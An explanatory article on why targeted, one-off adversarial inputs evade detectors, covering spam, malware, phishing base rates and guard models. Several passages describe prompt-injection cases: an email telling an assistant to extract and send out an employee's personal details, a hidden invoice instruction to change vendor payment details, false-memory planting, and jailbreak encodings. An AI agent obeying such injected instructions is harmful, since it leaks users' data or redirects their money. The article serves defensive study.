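# Why targeted, single-use adversarial inputs are hard to detect in advance, and what defenders can still do

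## What a targeted, single-use adversarial input is

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a system, or a person using it, make a mistake that serves the attacker. Examples include a spam email with its telltale words misspelled and a photograph with a few pixels altered so that image-recognition software labels it as the wrong object. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on the subject to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few careful changes to an email could trick the simple filters of the day while leaving the message readable. Ten years later, researchers found a similar weakness in the neural networks that recognise images, and the field grew quickly.

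Spam filters, virus scanners and the safeguards around AI systems are designed to recognise adversarial inputs before they do harm. Attacks sent in bulk are the easiest to catch. An attacker can also write an input for one victim and use it only once, which makes it much harder to detect in advance.

### The terms

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, hold that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. They criticise a large body of research for considering only small, often invisible changes to inputs that the system would otherwise handle correctly. Real attackers often don't need to keep their changes small or hidden. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past the copyright filter, and viewers will put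 up with the result.

An input also does not have to succeed to count as adversarial. Ian Goodfellow points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that if only successes counted, every system would by definition have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples, and nobody could measure whether a defence helped.

A targeted input is made for one particular system, organisation or person. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" in this sense and contrast it with "indiscriminate". The word also has another sense in the technical literature. *SoK* (2024), a formal study of what attackers know, calls an attack targeted if it makes a model give one chosen wrong answer (say, "dog" for a picture of a cat) and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

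A single-use input is sent once and not reused in a recognisable form. An attacker who changes only the company's name and sends the message to another firm has reused it.

Adversarial inputs are often both targeted and single-use, but they can be one without the other. In 2006 and 2007, spammers sent large volumes of messages as pictures to get round filters that read text. Defenders stored a hash of each known spam picture, which is a short code computed from the file, and blocked whatever matched. The spammers then added random noise to the pictures, which changed the hashes. These campaigns targeted nobody in particular, but each recipient could get a file that no one else had. Researchers went on to build filters that compared visual features, and two noisy copies of one picture may still look alike to such a filter, so whether a copy is recognisable depends on the detector. An attacker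 targeting one hospital, by contrast, may send the same false password notice to all four hundred of its staff. The first person to report it gives the security team a copy they can use to find and delete the rest.

An attacker can make a single-use input by computing a faint alteration for one photograph and one classifier, and need never use it again. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) shows a reusable input, a printed patch that makes software label an image as a toaster. Its makers optimised it to work from several viewpoints, so an attacker can carry it from scene to scene, and a defender who has obtained one knows what to look for.

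In email, the typical case is spear-phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for one recipient. For example, a finance clerk might receive a note in her manager's name about a project she is working on.

The newest cases involve AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as sending mail or opening files. The usual attack on them is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the model reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get output that the model's safeguards should block. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a prompt injection email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, but further down it includes instructions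 for any assistant processing the mailbox to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". It also states that the assistant has full authorization. The attack worked half the time in tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process.

### An email to an assistant that pays invoices

An attacker might target a company whose AI assistant reads incoming email and can pay invoices. The attacker learns who regularly supplies the company's packaging and writes one email in that supplier's name, with an invoice for a believable amount. In the email, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks and asks the assistant to update the account number on file before paying. The new account belongs to the attacker. The email contains no malware or suspicious links, and the attacker never sends it to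 anyone else.

Criminals already use something close to this. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported on research by the security company Barracuda, which described an invoice email with hidden text. The text instructed the AI that summarised the inbox to add a false priority item changing a vendor's payment details. An employee still had to make the transfer in that case, but the packaging company has handed that step to the assistant as well. Doing so comes close to giving the kind of broad standing instruction that OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against, such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

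### Detectors that judge one input at a time

The obvious safeguard is a filter in front of the assistant. In its simplest form this is a per-input detector: a function D that takes one input x and returns either "flag" or "pass". Most compute a score s(x) for how suspicious the input is, and flag it when the score reaches a threshold t:

D(x) = flag if s(x) ≥ t, and pass otherwise.

Past attacks may have shaped the function, but its output for today's email does not depend on what else arrived today. A stateful detector, by contrast, keeps a history of inputs and looks for patterns across them.

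The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that D flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If a filter flags 180 of 200 attack emails and 50 of 10,000 ordinary ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. Lowering the threshold flags more attacks but also more ordinary emails, so judging D requires both rates. It also requires the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are attacks, because when attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones.

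Detectors arrive at their scores in three usual ways.

- Signature matching compares the input with stored patterns from known attacks, such as the hashes of spam pictures. It makes few mistakes on exact copies and has nothing to say about an attack that nobody has recorded.
- A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of past attacks and harmless inputs, and scores a new input by its resemblance to each. It can catch variants that a signature would miss.
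- Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. It builds a statistical picture of normal traffic and flags what deviates from it. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* warns that this approach can produce many false positives, since plenty of unusual activity is innocent.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) recommends anomaly detection as a first line of defence against new attacks, but the attackers in its examples did something conspicuous and kept doing it. A gambling syndicate bought lottery tickets in bulk from a few shops, and a wave of people mined cryptocurrency on Google's cloud servers, where they were detected because mining changes how a server uses its resources over time. The false invoice, by contrast, is one email among many invoices, and its author has good reason to make it look like the others.

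In practice, defenders combine methods. Bursztein describes Gmail's filter as a reputation system together with several classifiers, so a spammer has to get the same message past all of them. A reputation system uses records about senders, so it goes beyond strict per-input detection. It can still miss attacks. The main email that Barracuda analysed got through partly because it came from a public-sector domain.

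### What the attacker may know

How easily an attacker can evade a detector depends on what they know about it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) consider three attackers. The first doesn't know the detector exists, which Carlini and Wagner regard as the weakest test, one that any defence should pass easily. The second knows what type of detector it is and how it was trained, but has no copy and must train a substitute to practise on. The third knows everything about the detector, including its parameters.

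An attacker who doesn't know how a detector works may still be able to learn its verdicts. If the packaging company uses a commercial mail filter, the attacker can open an account behind the same filter, send himself drafts and see which arrive. Bursztein describes underground services that test malware against all the antivirus products, so that its author can adjust it until none of them flags it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or no knowledge "black-box", whether or not he can submit queries. Attackers in between are "grey-box".

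An attacker can know the model without knowing the detector. The invoice assistant may well run on a model that anyone can rent, so the attacker can test the deception on it repeatedly until the only uncertainty is whether the input will get past the detector. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass is called an adaptive attack.

Attackers rarely know nothing about the system they target. Biggio and Roli observe that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the system performs, and can guess from that what kind of data its makers trained it on. For example, someone attacking an invoice assistant knows what invoices look like.

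An input can therefore also be new to its victim even if the attacker has practised extensively beforehand. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a research tool that writes an email to plant a false "fact" in an AI assistant's stored notes. The researchers trained it offline against a copy of such an assistant. It then writes each finished email in one attempt, without interacting with the victim. Against one popular agent running in the background, it succeeded in 87.5% of runs. Those runs began with the email already in the inbox, so they didn't test whether a spam filter would have stopped it. Still, a tool like this could make personal messages scalable, meaning that the cost of an attack grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked.

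### Before the first attack and after it

A reactive defence improves after an attack, when somebody reports a malicious email and the defender adds a signature or retrains the classifier. A proactive defence has to work the first time an attack is used. In the proactive routine Biggio and Roli describe, designers work out the likely threats, simulate the attacks and build countermeasures before they deploy the system. OpenAI does this at scale for its browser agent. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, the company trains language models to act as attackers and retrains the agent when they find a new class of successful attack. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes such preparation as a way to delay the adversary, who then has to spend more time, skill and money to find the next weakness.

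Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker goes first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker instead waits to see the deployed model and designs inputs against it, there is no fixed distribution to learn. A single-use input also gives the defender at most one sample, which arrives at the same time as the damage.

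Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), however, prove a result in favour of reactive defence in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, and an attacker picks a path in each round. Spending more on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it. They judge the defence by the attacker's return, which is payoff divided by cost. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system and, after each attack, shifts budget towards the routes the attacker used. Given enough rounds, the attacker's return is at most 1 + ε times what it would have been against the best fixed plan made in advance with full knowledge of the system. The number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, so a closer match takes more attacks.

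The theorem needs favourable conditions: no single attack can be catastrophic, the defender must be able to move its budget freely, and it must see how each attack was done. A company can survive a false invoice for a few thousand dollars, but perhaps not one that empties its account. The defender in this model learns routes of attack, which can recur even when the wording never does. After one loss, the packaging company can start telephoning suppliers about any change of bank details, which will help against the next false invoice however it is worded.

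### The case against relying on known patterns

The argument to test is that a detector built on known patterns gives little assurance against an input made to avoid them. A true-positive rate of 90% describes only the attacks in the trial. NIST's 2003 guidance on measuring intrusion detectors defines a signature-based system's coverage by counting its signatures; for other systems, the tester asks which of all *known* attacks the method could detect. The 90% rate would apply to new attacks if they were drawn at random from the same set. But the attacker who writes the false invoice is looking for an email outside that set, using whatever he knows about what it covers, and the rate does not measure his chance of finding one. Cryptography can often offer a formal proof of security under stated conditions. NIST's 2025 report notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable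 proofs, and that people adopt many of the defences because they appear to work in practice.

Not every such input gets through. A new input may share a trait with old attacks that the attacker overlooked, or it may be badly written. Blunt versions of the MemGhost email mostly failed. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports on phishers who padded their emails with hidden harmless text, in one case an entire romance novel, hoping an AI filter would judge the whole message innocent. The security company that found the emails had not seen the trick work. An input that passes the filter must still deceive the assistant. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT send private information to a third party fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. This is the company's own account, and it covers only attempts the company has noticed.

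## How detectors learn from past attacks, and what changes when an input is never reused

Virus scanners and spam filters have long relied on reactive defence. After somebody reports an attack, the defender analyses it and sends every protected machine an update that blocks later copies. How much harm this prevents depends on how many copies are still to come when the update takes effect.

### From the first victim to the first blocked copy

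In October 2017, Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment), began to spread in Russia and Ukraine. Microsoft (2017) published a timeline of how its antivirus software dealt with it. At 11:17 on 24 October, a user in St Petersburg downloaded a file that posed as a Flash update. The antivirus software held the file and sent a copy to Microsoft's servers, where a classifier put the probability that it was malware at 81.6%. To avoid blocking legitimate programs, Microsoft's default was to block only at 90% or above, so the file ran.

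Meanwhile, the servers opened the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where malware can do no damage, and recorded what it changed. A classifier that could also use this record put the probability that the file was malware at 90.7%. The software blocked the file when a user in Ukraine downloaded it 14 minutes after the first user, but nine people had already run it. From then on, the software could block the file by its hash alone for every customer connected to the service.

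Defences against phishing websites have been much slower. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked visits to fake copies of a large financial company's site, using the company's own logs. The logs recorded these visits because many of the copies load images and other files from the real site. Between October 2018 and September 2019, the average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it almost nine hours in, by which time 62.73% of its victims had visited. Browser warnings then took about seven more hours to reach their full effect. Attacks were still 71.51% as effective one hour after detection as they had been before it, and 43.55% as effective after two hours. The study covers bulk phishing against one brand and excludes spear-phishing.

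Some of the delay comes from waiting for reports. *PhishLang* (2024) describes reporting phishing pages that had been missed by Google Safe Browsing, the warning service built into Chrome, Firefox and Safari. After these reports, Safe Browsing's detection of one evasive type rose from 35% to 73%.

Distributing updates also takes time. Chrome used to check sites against a list on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) replaced this with a live check against a list on its servers, because by then most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes. The live list still contains only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe.

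One defender can take far longer to list a domain that another has already listed. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compares several blocklists with the one run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry consortium. One public list added domains a median of 64.4 days after the consortium had. The consortium itself took a median of 42.4 days to list a domain, but that time appears to be counted from registration, which may be long before the first victim, so it isn't comparable with the nine hours in *Sunrise to Sunset*.

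### How many uses a block prevents

Suppose an attacker would use an input N times if nobody stopped him, and the defender's block takes effect after k uses. Then:

uses prevented = N − k

For Bad Rabbit, k was 9. If 10,000 of Microsoft's customers would otherwise have run the file, blocking it after 14 minutes protected 9,991 of them, but the same response would have protected nobody if the attacker had meant to infect only nine people.

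A faster response reduces k, the number of times an input is used before defenders block it. But k is at least 1 in the reactive cycle, because the cycle starts only after somebody notices a use. For a single-use input, the total number of uses, N, is also 1, so the block prevents N − k = 1 − 1 = 0 uses, even if the response time falls from 14 minutes to one second.

The false invoice sent to the packaging company is an example. The company might learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks why nobody has paid. It could then send the email to its filter vendor, but even if the vendor added a signature within a minute, the signature would never match anything, because the attacker does not plan to send that email again.

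Many real attacks are used more than once but fewer than thousands of times. In a 2019 talk on phishing against Gmail users, Google's Elie Bursztein and Daniela Oliveira of the University of Florida distinguished bulk phishing from "boutique" phishing, which attackers write by hand for a few dozen people or organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, a boutique campaign lasted about seven minutes from when Google first saw it, against 13 hours for a bulk one. A defence that takes half an hour to reach users would arrive after a typical boutique campaign had ended, though it could still stop much of a bulk one. The talk included no such figure for spear-phishing aimed at a single person.

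Sharing reports between organisations helps when an attacker moves on to a second victim, provided the warning arrives before the attack does. Widup, presenting Verizon's breach data for 2015, reported that 75% of attacks spread from the first victim to the next within 24 hours.

### When a new input resembles an old one

N includes only the uses that the block can recognise, so it depends on the detector as well as the attacker. If a detector matches hashes and every copy of a malware file differs by a few bytes, N is 1 for each copy, as it was for the noisy spam pictures.

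Most malware is single-use if each distinct file is counted separately. Microsoft (2017) reported that about 96% of the malware files its antivirus software detected and blocked had appeared only once, on a single computer. Verizon's 2015 annual report, quoted in Palo Alto Networks' *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*, found that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to one organisation. Both figures are old, and both count files rather than attackers or methods, so one campaign can account for many files. In October 2018, a campaign that Microsoft named Dexphot tried to install files on thousands of devices and changed them every 20 to 30 minutes. A list of hashes would record these as a long series of unrelated files.

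The best-known figure of this kind for email comes from *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them* (Bursztein and Oliveira, 2019), which reported that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocked were new variations, never seen before. The slides for the talk, Google's *Deconstructing the phishing campaigns that target Gmail users*, make the weaker claim that 68% were "different from day to day". Bursztein told the audience that new messages weren't necessarily "radically different", but that attackers had tweaked them so that they no longer matched exactly.

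The 68% is a share of the emails that Gmail *blocked*, so it doesn't show how often new messages get through. Exact matching could not have caught that 68%, so some other part of the filter did. A new message can evade a list of known messages and still be caught by some detectors that have learned from them.

A learned detector can protect even the first person targeted. In April 2017, a Windows user downloaded a new variant of Spora, an existing family of ransomware, in a file that posed as a font. Microsoft's servers had no record of the file. The antivirus software kept it locked while a classifier examined it and estimated a probability above 95% that it was malware. The software quarantined the file within eight seconds of its first query to the servers. The result would have been the same if the attacker had made the file for this user alone.

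Microsoft handled Bad Rabbit in much the same way six months later but did not protect the first nine users, because the classifier's score fell short of the threshold. A faster verdict would not have helped them. They would have been protected if the file had looked more like malware the classifier already knew, or if the threshold had been lower. Microsoft notes that customers willing to accept more false alarms could have set the threshold low enough to protect even the first victim.

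Behaviour also often stays the same when the file changes. TechRadar reported that in March 2018 Windows Defender blocked 80,000 attacks by new variants of Dofoil, a malware family dating from 2011, because they behaved like malware it knew. But malware may have to run before it shows any behaviour. SecurityWeek quoted a critic, Corrons, who objected that Microsoft had caught one such outbreak only after the computers were infected, and that whatever had let the malware in could work again. For the invoice assistant, the behaviour that would reveal an attack is the payment itself.

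### Learning a jailbreak from one example

AI companies face the same problem with jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that outsiders have broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They therefore test how well a defence can recover after a handful of failures, rather than looking for one that never fails.

The researchers put a guard in front of each of three language models, a smaller model that screens prompts before they reach the main model. They then attacked these systems with six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence as little as one successful example of each. In the central step, which they call proliferation, another language model reads the example, summarises its strategy and writes new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. In the most successful version, the researchers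 retrained the guard on these imitations together with harmless prompts, and reset its threshold so that the system would refuse about as many requests as before.

Retraining the guard on imitations of one example of each strategy cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average, and that of variants the guard had not seen by 93.6%. One strategy, for instance, writes the harmful request in code. The guard's examples used ASCII codes or the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the unseen variant used Morse code. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. After retraining on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. Regular expressions, which match fixed patterns of text, also did well against the original strategies, but their performance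 dropped more than the guard's against the variants.

The guard can therefore learn much more than the wording of the prompt it was shown, but it still needs an example that somebody has recognised as a jailbreak. The benchmark assumes that a later check can identify a harmful answer after the user has received it, so the first attacker keeps that answer. The researchers also prepared the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could probe the updated guard and adjust. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it.

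Rapid response helps when an attacker returns with a similar input. Many jailbreakers would have to return, because one answer is rarely enough for a long project, and some may try a mild request before a dangerous one. Peng and colleagues consider the method better suited to these cases than to those where a single output can cause serious harm. An attacker who needs only one payment from one company can also stop after the first success.

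### Faster cycles since 2024

Later work has tried to find the first example of a new attack sooner and to update detectors faster. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested how well LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard, handled unfamiliar disguises. It blocked 72% of 100 harmful prompts in plain English. When the researchers rewrote the same prompts with three techniques the guard had not learned, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. The last figure was for Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits.

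Their own guard looks for unfamiliar prompts without waiting for a report. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one, allowing for how widely prompts normally vary. If a prompt is far from both, the guard flags it as unfamiliar and uses it for retraining. The guard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks in the test and took a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. It was helped by training that had included other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts.

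A harmful prompt can still look ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that the security company Sangfor has updated in live use since April 2026. They ran AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation found in their customers' traffic, and its detector never fired because the prompts looked like normal traffic.

In Sangfor's system, staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new disguise, such as putting requests into classical Chinese, many of the harmless samples use it too, so the guard doesn't learn to block all classical Chinese. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, though the team reporting this includes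 the company's own researchers.

Those 30 examples need not all be attacks on customers, because staff also collect techniques from research papers, security forums and their own tests. The system also searches live traffic for unfamiliar topics, but it passes a group of similar conversations to a human only when the group reaches 30. This threshold reduces the noise reviewers see, but it also means that a one-off conversation will not reach them by this route.

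*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that draws on published attacks. It searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers weekly or monthly, favouring the more popular datasets. If an attacker never publishes his method, the search will miss it until somebody else discovers it.

Defenders can also try to supply the first example, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker. If it finds an attack before any criminal does, k can fall to zero. In one case described by TechInformed, the automated attacker placed an email in a test inbox with instructions for the AI agent to send a resignation note. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and followed the instructions. After an update, the system flagged the attempt. This method protects against a criminal's one-off email only to the extent that the email resembles something the automated attacker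 has already tried. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

### New strings, new variants and new techniques

A previously unseen input may be new in one of three ways, some of which are much harder to detect than others.

A new string is an old attack in different characters or bytes, such as a Dexphot file after its latest change or last week's phishing email with another order number. Exact signatures miss it, but looser signatures that match the unchanged parts can still catch it, as can learned classifiers and behavioural detectors. Attackers can produce new strings automatically in any quantity, which is why the counts of unique files are so high.

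A new variant applies a known technique in an unrecorded way, such as using Morse code where earlier jailbreaks used a Caesar cipher. Hand-written patterns are unreliable against such variants. A classifier trained on many examples of the technique will often recognise the variant, and training on imitations like those Peng and colleagues generated makes this more likely. However, the variant may still score just below the classifier's threshold.

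Signatures don't work against a new technique, and training a classifier on older techniques may help only a little. Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's guard on jailbreaks written in mathematical symbols, using a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The original guard scored 57.95. Five rounds of training on other threats raised its score to only 68.67, and one further round on the mathematical technique itself raised it to 97.00. Anomaly detection can help if the technique makes the input look strange, as Base64 does, but it is weaker against spear-phishing and other attacks written to look normal.

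Attackers have less reason to invent a technique than to reword a message, which takes little effort and is getting easier. Many inputs whose exact text is used only once therefore rely on a technique with a long history, and N − k can be large when the defender counts uses of the technique. The wording of the false invoice is new, for example, but criminals have been sending companies false changes of bank details for years, and a classifier could learn to recognize such requests. It would have trouble telling them from real ones, because honest suppliers also change banks and write much the same email when they do.

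## Rare attacks and false alarms

A classifier that can't reliably distinguish fraudulent requests to change bank details from real ones will sometimes flag a real one. These false alarms matter more when there are many honest requests for each fraudulent one. Spear-phishing is so rare that a detector whose error rate seems low can still raise thousands of false alarms for every attack it catches.

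### The probability that a flagged email is an attack

Let b be the base rate, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Out of N emails, bN are attacks, and the detector flags TbN of them. The other (1 − b)N emails are harmless, and it flags F(1 − b)N of those. The probability that a flagged email is an attack is therefore:

P(attack | flag) = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a detector, and the result is the detector's precision. The earlier example filter had a T of 0.9 and an F of 0.005, and 180 of the 230 emails it flagged (78%) were attacks. But about 2% of the emails in that trial were attacks. If only one email in 10,000 is an attack, the same filter's precision is 1.8%, or one real attack in every 57 alerts.

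Trials often contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. In a survey of phishing research also titled *SoK*, Das, Baki and colleagues (2019) criticise researchers for testing detectors on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages. If a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds, its precision (the share of flagged messages that are attacks) is 90% in such a test, but only 50% when one message in ten is an attack.

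The base rate was far lower still in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which used records of about 370 million emails sent over almost four years at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten spear-phishing attacks among them. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 370,000 false alarms. Even if a detector had caught ten attacks, only about one alert in 37,000 would have been real. The laboratory may have missed some attacks, but even if there were 1,000 and the detector caught them all, only about one alert in 370 would have been real.

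Catching more of the attacks improves precision only slightly. T cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 0.9 improves precision by at most a ninth, whereas cutting F to a tenth of its value improves precision almost tenfold when attacks are this rare. For half of the laboratory's alerts to be real, the detector could have raised only about ten false alarms in four years.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and paper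 mills, which suggested that most people would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

False alarms are less of a problem for bulk phishing because it is more common than targeted attacks. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, counted over 800,000 phishing emails and about 4 billion clean ones in the inboxes of thousands of organisations, or roughly one in 5,000. If a detector caught every phishing email but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, about one in six of its alerts would be correct.

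The absence of an alert means little when attacks are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would have correctly classified more than 99.99999% of the laboratory's emails.

### Prompt-injection detectors at low false-positive rates

The same arithmetic applies to filters that screen what AI agents read. A filter that checks every tool result will see far more harmless results than injected ones, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how many attacks such filters catch when they wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. Even 1% may be too high for an agent that works in many steps. If a harmless task involves 20 tool results and errors are independent, the filter will interrupt about 18% of such tasks.

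At that 1% false-alarm rate, the detectors in *From Detection to Decision* (2026) caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, and the paper concludes that none was fit to block inputs on its own. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 80 alerts from the best detector would be a real attack.

Some results for email look better. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports how the defences in a prompt-injection contest performed on 1,000 emails from Enron, the defunct energy company. A text classifier flagged none, while the other defences flagged between 4.0% and 5.7%. If the packaging company receives 400 emails a day, a 5% rate means 20 false alarms. The classifier could still have a true false-positive rate of 0.3%, since a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of flagging nothing in a sample of 1,000. At the Berkeley laboratory, which handled about 263,000 emails on a typical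 day, that rate would have meant nearly 800 false alarms. Only a test on millions of harmless emails can show that a detector is good enough for an organisation of that size.

### Why unusual emails are mostly harmless

Anomaly detection can flag spear-phishing emails because they often come from a new sender, or from a familiar name at an unfamiliar address. A great deal of ordinary mail does too, so flagging these traits also produces false alarms.

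At the Berkeley laboratory, about 40% of sender names appeared in exactly one email, and over 60% appeared in three or fewer. Ho and colleagues considered flagging every email from a new name, except names that later became regular correspondents. This would still have raised over 1.1 million alerts, and no real detector could apply the exception because it depends on emails that haven't been sent yet. Security staff looked at a random sample of the flagged emails and found conference invitations, mailing-list notices, adverts for trial software and messages from help desks.

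Checking only familiar names didn't solve the problem, because 52% of the names that appeared on at least 100 emails had been used with more than one address. People write from personal accounts, different people share a name such as John Smith, and one charity may use separate addresses for donations and for help. In all, 1,347,744 emails, about 950 a day, came from an address not previously seen with the sender's name. Unfamiliar links were also a poor warning sign, because over half of the links employees clicked in emails led to pages nobody at the laboratory had visited before.

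Earlier spear-phishing detectors, which compared each email with its sender's past habits or writing style, had false-positive rates of 1% or more. That would have produced over 2,500 alerts a day at the laboratory.

Harmless prompts vary in much the same way. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts about security topics, taken from public collections. One detector that did almost perfectly on data like its training set wrongly flagged about a third of these prompts. They were chosen to be difficult, so a company would not see this rate in daily use, but a security team's mail might well contain many like them.

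### Scoring senders and links

Ho and colleagues narrowed the problem to emails that lead the reader to a fake login page, the kind that had succeeded against the laboratory. Such an email does no harm until somebody clicks its link, so the detector scored only emails with a clicked link, about 2 million of the 370 million. This step alone raised the base rate about 180-fold and kept every attack whose link the laboratory saw an employee click.

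For privacy reasons, the researchers never received the text of the emails. They had anonymised records of email headers, web visits and logins, from which they calculated four numbers for each clicked link. Two described the link's reputation: how often employees had already visited the same host (the site's full domain name), and how many days before the email arrived one of them had first done so. The other two described the sender, and depended on how the attacker might be posing:

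- An attacker may use a trusted person's name with a different address. Here the detector counted the days on which that name and address had already appeared together, and the weeks in which the name had sent mail on every working day. A high number of such weeks is suspicious, because attackers borrow names that people know.
- An attacker may invent an identity, such as "IT Support Team". The detector counted the earlier days on which the name had sent mail, and those on which the address had.
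- An attacker may write from an employee's hijacked account. If the employee's login came from a new internet address, the detector estimated its city and counted how many colleagues had logged in from there, and how often this employee had.

A standard classifier would have needed many labelled attacks to learn how to weigh these numbers. When only a handful of emails among millions are attacks, it can reach near-perfect accuracy by labelling every email harmless. *Thwarting Sophisticated Enterprise Attacks* (Ho, 2020) adds that organisations cannot easily make up for this shortage by sharing examples, because the attacks are tailored to their victims and the details are sensitive.

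### Directed Anomaly Scoring

Directed Anomaly Scoring is the method Ho and colleagues devised to rank clicked emails without labelled attacks. For each feature, the researchers decide in advance which direction is suspicious. The score of an email E is then:

score(E) = the number of other emails X for which E is at least as suspicious as X on every feature

The detector sorts the emails by score and gives the highest-scoring ones to the security team, up to the number the team has agreed to examine. In an invented example with four emails and only two features, a lower number is more suspicious for both features.

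| Clicked email | Earlier visits to the link's host | Earlier days with mail from the address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: password notice from "IT Support" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B: conference invitation from a new sender | 4,000 | 2 | 1 |
| C: obscure link from an old colleague | 3 | 600 | 0 |
| D: regular newsletter | 9,000 | 300 | 0 |

Email A has lower numbers than B, C and D in both columns, so it scores 3. B has lower numbers than only D in both columns, so it scores 1. C has a rarer link than B or D, but it scores 0 because its sender is the best known of the four. D also scores 0, because its link is the most common. If the team has time to review only one alert, it reviews A.

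Standard anomaly detection could easily flag different emails. A method based on statistically rare values may flag D because its number of visits is exceptionally high, even though a popular link is reassuring. C is unusual in one respect and normal in the other. Directed Anomaly Scoring gives its highest scores to emails that are suspicious in every respect.

Ranking a month of emails at the end of the month would find attacks too late, so the working version ranks the past month's clicks each night and stores the most suspicious ones, keeping 30 times as many as the daily alert budget allows. When somebody clicks a link during the day, the detector raises an alert if that click is at least as suspicious on every feature as one or more of the stored clicks. Alerts can therefore go over budget on some days.

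### What the detector found

The laboratory's analysts already handled a few hundred alerts a day from other systems and agreed to take ten more a day. Ho and colleagues divided these ten among the three kinds of impersonation: four for borrowed names, four for invented identities and two for hijacked accounts. They tested the detector on the period from September 2013 to January 2017.

The detector found 17 of 19 spear-phishing campaigns. Seven of the 19 were successful attacks already in the laboratory's incident database, including one security exercise, and the detector found six of them. It also found two successful attacks that the laboratory had not known about, and nine of the ten campaigns in which an employee clicked the link but did not enter a password. Both missed campaigns used invented identities. One hosted its fake login page on Dropbox, so the link had an excellent reputation,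 and the connection was encrypted, so the laboratory's network monitor could not record the visit.

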